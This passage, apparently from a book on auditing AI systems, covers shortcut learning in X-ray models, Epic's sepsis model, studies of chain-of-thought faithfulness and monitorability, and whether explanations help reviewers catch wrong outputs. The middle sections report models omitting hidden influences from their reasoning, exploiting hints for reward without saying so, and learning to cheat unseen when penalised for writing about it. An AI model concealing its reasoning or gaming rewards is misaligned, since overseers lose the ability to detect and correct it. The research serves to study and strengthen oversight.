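The attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources of the positive and negative images.

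An attribution map can highlight things a model doesn't use, so the researchers tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray and running the network again. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which generally had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive set, also raised the predicted odds.

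The researchers succeeded where participants in the 2022 study struggled partly because of the order in which they worked. A drop in accuracy on outside data gave them a reason to look for a cue. They then used the maps to find candidates and the swaps to confirm one of them. It also helped that the markers were visible. A subtle difference in image processing might have been just as useful to the network but much harder to notice on a map.

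Testing on outside data alone would not have exposed every shortcut, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. Patient position, for instance, differed between positive and negative images in both the US-based and the Spanish collections, so a network that relied on it could pass an outside test without learning anything about lungs. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

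### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

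The weakness of Epic's sepsis prediction model became clear when researchers outside the company linked its scores to patient outcomes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Epic's fact sheet had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

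In 1,000 hospitalisations at those rates, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them and miss 47, and it would also flag about 170 patients who did not have sepsis.

The study needed accurate times, but no attributions or access to the inside of the model. The first model used antibiotics as an input, so a score that rose after a doctor had ordered them could simply reflect the doctor's own judgement. The researchers therefore left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened.

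The evaluation also needed a definition of sepsis, and Epic disputed the results partly on that ground. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition and not the clinically meaningful one. Monitoring systems often require a similar choice about what counts as a "true outcome", and the same log can make a model look good or bad depending on who makes that choice.

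Results also depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside studies found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not tell how well the model worked on its own patients from Michigan's results.

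Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the original type of model with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The hospitals used the new version for alerts and ran the old one silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

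| Measure, across the four systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but the sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts.

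The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without having had a blood count. The researchers left them out because the model's scores are unreliable in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Alerts can also affect the outcomes used to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests the effect was small, but the researchers could not rule it out. They also did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

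### False alarms and the duty to act

The number of false alarms depends heavily on whether one counts flagged patients or individual alerts. The first Epic model's positive predictive value of 12% means about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, another review, gives about 109 alerts per true case, presumably because it counts repeated alerts about the same patient. The second version produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

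Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a set period after the first, such as eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate. They suggest a second check, such as a nurse's bedside assessment, to separate real cases from false ones.

Drift monitors have the same difficulty. If the lender tests 20 fields every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will get one false alarm a week on average. Lowering the chance to 0.1% cuts this to about one a year, but the monitor will take longer to detect a real change. With very large samples, such as 50,000 applications, a statistical test can also detect shifts too small to matter. The lender should therefore set thresholds by the size of change that would affect its decisions, as well as by statistical significance.

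An accurate alert doesn't help if nobody has to respond to it, as OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face breach showed. At a lender, the engineer who receives a drift alert often has no authority to stop automatic approvals, and the manager who has that authority may never see the alert. Before launch, the lender could name one person who must respond to each serious alert within a fixed time and who can suspend the model or send its decisions to human reviewers. If the log records that person's response and reasons, an auditor can later distinguish alerts that someone investigated and dismissed from alerts that nobody read.

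Hospitals can also keep using a model after evidence of its failure becomes public. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of them may have tested it on their own patients and found that it worked well enough. But according to the 2026 study, health systems commonly adopt such tools without local validation. A hospital that never links the scores to its own patients' outcomes cannot know how well the model works for them.

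## What a language model's written reasoning is evidence of

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which a loan-scoring model cannot do. When the email agent attached another customer's statement, its transcript contained the sentence "The newest file in the folder is the one to attach." An auditor could use that sentence to explain the mistake, but only if it is faithful. An auditor could also use it to judge the validity of the agent's reasoning. The sentence might have served as a warning if somebody had read it in time, but that use depends on monitorability, which is how well a given observer can detect a given behaviour from the reasoning text, actions and outputs.

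### Four versions of "the reasoning"

An auditor who asks a company for the model's reasoning could receive very different things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access by how close each is to the model's computation. For a slightly longer version of the email agent's run, they might look like this:

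| Level | What the auditor sees (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes and produces text |
| Raw chain of thought | "She wants her March statement. None of these files has her name on it. The newest is probably hers." |
| Provider's summary | "Located the customer's March statement and attached it." |
| Explanation for the user | "Here is the March statement you asked for." |

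Each step down the table can omit or add information. The model computes a huge number of values for each word it writes, so the raw text can omit an influence on the answer or offer a reason that played no part in it. A summary may drop hesitation and changes of mind, add unsupported claims, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. In this example, the summary states "probably hers" as a fact. The explanation for the user may also be shaped to be clear, persuasive or consistent with company policy. Li and colleagues tested only the first two levels and support their account of summaries and user explanations by argument alone.

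In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 publicly downloadable models and searched their raw reasoning and final answers for words that referred to the hints. On average, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the raw reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because a keyword search is crude and the answer to a multiple-choice question may contain little besides the choice. But an auditor who had only the answers would have missed most of the references.

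Developers have reasons to withhold the raw text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Raw text can also be hard to read. In one report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning. A log should therefore be labeled with the version of the reasoning it holds.

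### The hint experiment

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the cue.

Suppose a model answers B, then switches to C after reading that a Stanford professor favours C. If its written reasoning gives only a chemistry argument for C, it has probably left out something that affected the answer.

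Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models cues, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the right option was always in the same position. As Young recounts, these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

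Young repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The share also varied by type of hint, from 79.4% for an answer key obtained through unauthorised access to 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

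These percentages are much less precise than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. To explain the gap, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge, another language model, accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), classified the text of the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked as the most faithful of the 12 models under one method and seventh under another.

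Some of the switches may also be unrelated to the hint. With four options, an answer that changed at random would match the hinted one about a third of the time. A model that mentions a hint may still misdescribe how much the hint affected its answer. The test is therefore better for detecting omissions across many cases than for showing that any one text is faithful.

### Cues that arrive through tools

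Most hint experiments put the cue in the user's message, but an agent also reads emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a cue matters. They asked 15 open-weight models for a view on topics such as a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's politics, worded identically whether it came in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. This information was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

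Gema and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. They looked at answers that matched the user's views. On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

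Some answers probably matched the user's views by chance, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same pattern. The researchers had also written the tool calls in advance, so the models did not choose to look at the information. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who investigates agents by reading their reasoning. If a stray instruction in a retrieved file influenced the email agent, the reasoning may not mention it, and the auditor would need to check the file itself in the record of what the model received.

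### Scoring ordinary transcripts

Hint experiments can't test a transcript that already exists, because someone has to plant the hint before the model answers. Researchers have therefore proposed automatic scores for faithfulness. A typical method deletes each reasoning step in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes. Smaller changes result in a lower faithfulness score.

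In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared step-removal scores with human judgements, using the 633 texts that had such scores in a benchmark of about 1,300 labelled reasoning texts from four models. The score's AUC was 0.349, where 0.5 is guessing, so given one faithful and one unfaithful text, it rated the unfaithful one as more faithful about 65% of the time. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often recover when a step is missing, whereas an answer that rests on a rationalisation may change when part of the rationalisation is missing.

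Labelling every wrong answer as unfaithful did better, with an AUC of 0.696, because 69% of the texts that people had labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. This isn't a usable detector, since an auditor often doesn't know which answers are wrong, but it suggests that some scores detect errors more than unfaithfulness. A language model prompted to act as a judge did best, with an AUC of 0.782. Its AUC was 0.830 when the answer was right but only 0.679 when it was wrong, which is when an investigator would most want to tell an honest mistake from a rationalisation.

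The human labels may be unreliable. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues that people may be unable to judge whether a text reflects a modern model's internal reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues point to a separate 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, which constructed cases with a known ground truth and also found that related scores performed below chance. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence against relying on this kind of score.

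A developer cannot assume that a gain on one score will carry over to another. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares scores based on editing the text with scores based on removing knowledge from the model. It finds that the two kinds are related but measure different things, and recommends reporting several scores together.

There is also evidence that what models write about themselves is informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models tried to predict how another model would answer related questions. They were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate when they saw that model's explanation of an earlier answer, and for the best models this corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Chains of thought gave similar results. An explanation can evidently contain information about a model's criteria and still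 omit a particular influence, such as a hint.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Testing validity means comparing the reasoning with the problem, which does not require knowing what happened inside the model. The comparison is difficult when the reasoning is written in ordinary prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school-maths problems where a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use.

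In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than that, so 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each marsh, so it has 21 of those. To find the total organs in a manatee, the model must add the salivary glands to the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees to the ilea instead, it gets the same total, because both numbers are 21, and can still reach the correct answer. The step is still wrong because it counts manatees as organs.

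The researchers' program checks that every quantity has been defined before the model uses it, that each step uses the right inputs, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. It doesn't check whether the model should have added or multiplied, so a text can pass and still give a wrong answer. The researchers trained small models only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23.

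| Operations | Correct answers, out of 4,096 | Share of correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, a reader could not find the fault in just over half of the invalid solutions without checking them against the problem. These solutions were well formed and their arithmetic was correct, but nearly all of them used the wrong quantity somewhere.

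The researchers then trained other models on damaged solutions. In one version, they scrambled the words and symbols in the first 10% of each solution's sentences into an unreadable block. The resulting model solved 60.1% of the hardest problems, against 58.0% for the model trained on clean solutions. None of its solutions passed the check, because it had learned to begin with a scrambled block, which the checker rejects, but most of the remaining sentences were intact. When 30% was scrambled, the model solved 75% of problems requiring 15 operations, compared with 99% for the model trained on clean solutions and 25% for a model trained to give only the answer. The scrambled text evidently helped the model to compute, even though nobody could read all of it as an argument.

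A third group of models was trained on solutions to unrelated problems and still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. Puduppully and colleagues present this as evidence that a solution can be "pure ritual," but the model that wrote no solution got 88%, so the result mostly shows that the shorter problems did not require written steps.

They also tested whether concise solutions are a sign of planning. The clean model almost never computed a quantity it didn't need. Another model was trained on solutions that computed everything, and only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps. So a concise chain of thought may reflect only the style of the training data.

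These models had 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current commercial systems, and learned only one kind of artificial problem. Puduppully and colleagues say that the results should not be extrapolated directly to leading models. They did not test faithfulness, and they note that a model may do useful internal work that its invalid text doesn't show. The study is useful to an auditor mainly for its method. The email agent's claim about the newest file looks reasonable until someone compares it with the list of file owners, which is possible only if the log includes that list.

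### Useful without being fully faithful

A monitor often has a narrower task than explaining a model's answer. To stop the misdirected email, it only has to detect that the agent is about to send a file without confirming whose it is. The agent's sentence about the newest file is enough to raise that concern, even if the agent actually picked the file because it came first in the list.

Korbak and colleagues made the broader case for this kind of monitoring in a 2025 paper subtitled *A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*. According to Li and colleagues, Korbak's group treats tests of faithfulness as indirect measures of monitorability. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), measure it directly by testing whether a monitor can accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The property might be an influence on the answer, a step the agent took, or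 a feature of the result, such as cheating on a coding task. Because the same text can show one of these properties but not another, no single figure describes a model's monitorability.

Monitoring may be more reliable on tasks that a model cannot complete without writing down intermediate results, because a monitor can read those results. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that models struggled to evade monitors on such tasks. They argued that earlier failures, including many hint experiments, involved questions the models could answer without writing anything, so the text could be a rationalisation added afterwards.

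Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that this is not always enough. They asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, and looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis if it had to answer immediately. They then removed one fact from the description and sampled at least 1,000 new responses to see how often the model still got the diagnosis right. The share of correct responses that must have depended on that fact is at least:

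```
R = (p_with - p_without) / p_with
```

Here p_with and p_without are the rates of correct diagnosis with and without the fact. If a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time when not, then sex contributed to at least 20% of its correct responses when given. Monitorable written reasoning should mention sex as an influence in at least that share of those responses.

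For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%, but they almost never appeared in its reasoning as influences. When the researchers added the patient's sex only after the model had written the reasoning that settled its answer, the effect was about 7% of its usual size. This suggests that sex normally affected the reasoning as the model wrote it, without appearing there as a reason.

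The study used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. It still predicts that reasoning will become monitorable when a behaviour itself requires many consecutive steps of thought. This seems plausible for a complicated plan to break into a server, but much less so for a bias that only tips a decision.

### Two case studies of monitors

Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, and vice versa. In their first case study, models looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a pattern in DeepSeek-14B's activations associated with identifying a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. They take this as some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the model's computation.

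A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each juror had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human grade for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while a rule that always answered "correct" would have matched 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it accepted a confident explanation of how hidden characters would cause a memory error, although the error could not occur because the functions involved all stop at the same character.

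In the second study, models answered factual questions that came with a false hint from an authority. A monitor correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning text added nothing to the monitor's accuracy. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the hint's effect failed.

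Both studies are weaker than the argument they illustrate. The difference between 15 and 11 changed verdicts is small, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the security reasoning was faithful. The result also depends on whether the jury had the expertise to grade a technical analysis, and a better monitor might have it. In the second study, the failure to find a compact mechanism is little evidence about whether the text was faithful. The studies do support the more practical point that a monitor's score means little without a baseline. Anyone who claims that reasoning text helps should compare the monitor with a simple rule and with a monitor that sees only the actions.

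Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links the claim depends on: from the model's computation to its text, from the text to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict. For each link, they would state whether tests supported it, failed to support it, or were never run. In the second study, a university could then use the monitor to flag similar cases, but could not show students the text as an account of how the model reached its answer.

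### What developers report

Recent reports from developers suggest that monitoring is becoming harder. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." OpenAI released the model even though it can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning and has more control over what its reasoning text contains.

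Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but says its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models, although its internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving in more powerful models. These companies use different tests and mostly run them themselves, so readers can't use the results to rank the models.

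If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. So even if OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the attack on Hugging Face is true of the models involved, the same monitoring may miss a similar attack by later models.

### Which conclusions a transcript supports

Assuming that the log is accurate, the email agent's transcript supports some conclusions directly. Others need an experiment or a second record.

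| Conclusion | Is the transcript enough? |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote that it would attach the newest file, then attached it. | Yes. |
| The stated reason does not justify sending the file. | Yes, if the log also shows who owned each file. |
| A written plan to bypass an approval check is grounds for stopping the run. | Yes, as a warning. It doesn't prove that the agent would have carried out the plan. |
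| The agent chose the file because it was the newest. | No. Someone has to change the dates and run the agent again. |
| A note in another file had no influence, because the reasoning never mentions it. | No. Someone has to remove the note and run the agent again. |
| The run was safe, because the monitor found nothing suspicious. | No. The company needs to know how often the monitor misses this kind of behaviour. |

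To test the stated reason, the auditor could copy the folder, give a different file the latest date without changing the order of the list, and run the same version of the agent 100 times. If the agent usually attaches the newest file, the date probably matters. If it usually attaches the first file in the list instead, the stated reason is probably false. Either result describes how the agent tends to behave but can't establish what influenced one particular response, as Bürger and colleagues point out about their own experiments. The auditor could therefore report the likely cause of the misdirected email, but not with certainty.

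## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

Few people who act on AI outputs can rerun a system 100 times to test its stated reasons. Marsh, who confirmed the loan refusal, had an application form, a score and perhaps a list of feature attributions. Lenders employ reviewers like Marsh partly to catch the model's mistakes, and seeing the model's reasons seems likely to help them catch more. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing those who see an explanation with those who don't.

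### Why trust and agreement are poor measures

Suppose the lender takes 100 old loans and knows which ones the borrowers repaid. A new version of the model recommends approving or refusing each loan, and 20 of its recommendations are wrong. Three similar reviewers then make the final decisions. One sees no explanations, one sees explanations of type A, and one sees explanations of type B.

| Hypothetical result | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
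|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 74 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| All recommendations accepted | 72 | 92 | 72 |
| Right final decisions | 76 | 76 | 84 |

Explanation A makes the reviewer agree with the model much more often, and the reviewer would probably report more trust in it. But the reviewer accepts ten more correct recommendations and ten more wrong ones, which cancel out. Explanation B does not change how often the reviewer agrees with the model, but it prevents eight bad decisions. A vendor who measured only trust or agreement would therefore choose A.

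The second row measures over-reliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) defines as the share of an AI's wrong suggestions that people accept. People rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones, so a study has to report the measures in both of the first two rows.

The accuracy of the final decisions can also mislead if the model is much better than the reviewer. If the model were right about 95 loans and the reviewers accepted the same proportions as before, explanation A would raise the number of right decisions from 79 to about 88. But the reviewer would still accept nine in ten of the model's mistakes, and the lender would get 95 right decisions by using the model without a reviewer. A more demanding standard is complementary performance, in which a person and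 an AI together do better than either does alone.

Accepting a wrong output can still be a reasonable decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the output was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether relying on it was sensible given what the person could know. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation from a model with a record of 99% accuracy has followed a good strategy even when that recommendation is wrong. Most of the experiments measure reliance by outcome, which is also what matters to an applicant the lender wrongly refuses.

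### Apartment prices in New York

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression model. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds the results, so the researchers could show exactly how the model worked without a post-hoc explanation, which might be unfaithful.

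In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw predictions from a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. Every group saw the same facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between those four came from how the researchers presented the model.

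After 10 practice apartments, each participant worked through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, even though the model was more accurate than the participants. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

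To find the reason, the researchers first repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels. The results were much the same, so New York's unusual prices did not explain them. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a line of text pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the harm from seeing the coefficients almost disappeared for them.

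Both results fit the researchers' suggestion that the coefficients overloaded people, who then missed the strange layout. If so, a plain warning that an input is unusual may help a reviewer more than an explanation. The lender could give this warning without explaining the model, for example by flagging applicants whose combination of income and debts was rare in the training data.

The participants were online workers who received a flat $2.50 and lost nothing by making a bad estimate. The finding about mistakes is also based on two apartments, which had the same kind of oddity and always came last.

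### Explanations compared with a confidence score

In the apartment study, people using the model did worse than the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the average error as about $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people using the model and $200,000 for the model alone. It reports the same pattern in seven other studies that had found benefits from explanations. In one of these, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, people using the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. When the AI alone is more accurate than people, an explanation can improve results just by making people agree with the AI more often.

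Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They used 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, which participants labeled as positive or negative, and 20 logic questions like those on US law school admission tests. They chose the items so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who could earn bonuses for accuracy too high to reach by copying the AI.

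The comparison group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, such as 63%. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually the text with highlights on the words that LIME had identified as most influencing the AI's answer. For the logic questions, no automatic method gave reasonable explanations, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

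On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

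On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which can't be seen in the averages. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the AI less. That is a guess made after seeing the results, but the book review result is still a reason not to summarise the study as showing that explanations always increase over-reliance.

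For some groups, a researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand to serve as explanations. This did not significantly improve accuracy, although more people called the AI useful. On the beer reviews, 70% did so with one type of handmade explanation, compared with 57% with the confidence score alone. In a sample of participants' written comments, 29 people said they used the explanations to read faster, and only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

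The researchers also tried highlighting the words that supported each possible label. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Evidently, doubting the AI's answer isn't enough if reviewers can't work out the right one.

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation, so the result weakens the case for using explainability modules to catch wrong outputs. But confidence scores don't help reviewers catch the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. Bansal and colleagues also had to correct their model's scores before using them because the raw scores were unreliable.

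### Data scientists, empty explanations and clinicians

The online workers in these experiments may not have known how to use an explanation. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, who presumably do know how, observing 11 as they worked with tools such as SHAP and surveying 197 more. Bansal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can lead data scientists to trust a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it. The earlier test with dog photographs, which also included many people with machine-learning experience, had a similar result.

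People may also respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw "placebic" ones, which had the form of a reason but contained no information. People reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. With about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and it did not measure whether anyone accepted bad advice. Still, the result adds to the case against using trust ratings to judge an explainability module.

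The most relevant test for professional work is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023). In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time.

They then saw predictions from a standard model on some cases and from a systematically biased model on others. In half of the design, the predictions came with explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the prediction.

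| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | -11.3 points | -9.1 points |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The clinicians were trained to judge X-rays themselves, but this expertise did not protect them. Unlike in Bansal and colleagues' study, the explanations did not make matters worse, but they did not help much in the situation where a hospital would most want them to. The clinicians were answering an online survey, though, and might have taken more care with a real patient.

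### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier. Many earlier experiments used explanations that did not do this. For example, when the task is to answer a question about a passage, checking a written explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage.

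Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's wrong outputs. Participants had to say which of four exits connected to the start, and a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

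The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but not measurably in the medium (25 by 25) or small (10 by 10) ones. Tracing a path through a small maze takes little effort with or without help, but in a large one, following a highlighted line is much quicker than searching.

A second study described the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", instead of highlighting it. People who saw these directions over-relied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. Both formats gave the same information, so the difference came from the effort of matching each word to a square.

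The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version, and each faced just three wrong suggestions. In a fourth study, with 114 people, over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent, which suggests that people can check more carefully when they have a reason to.

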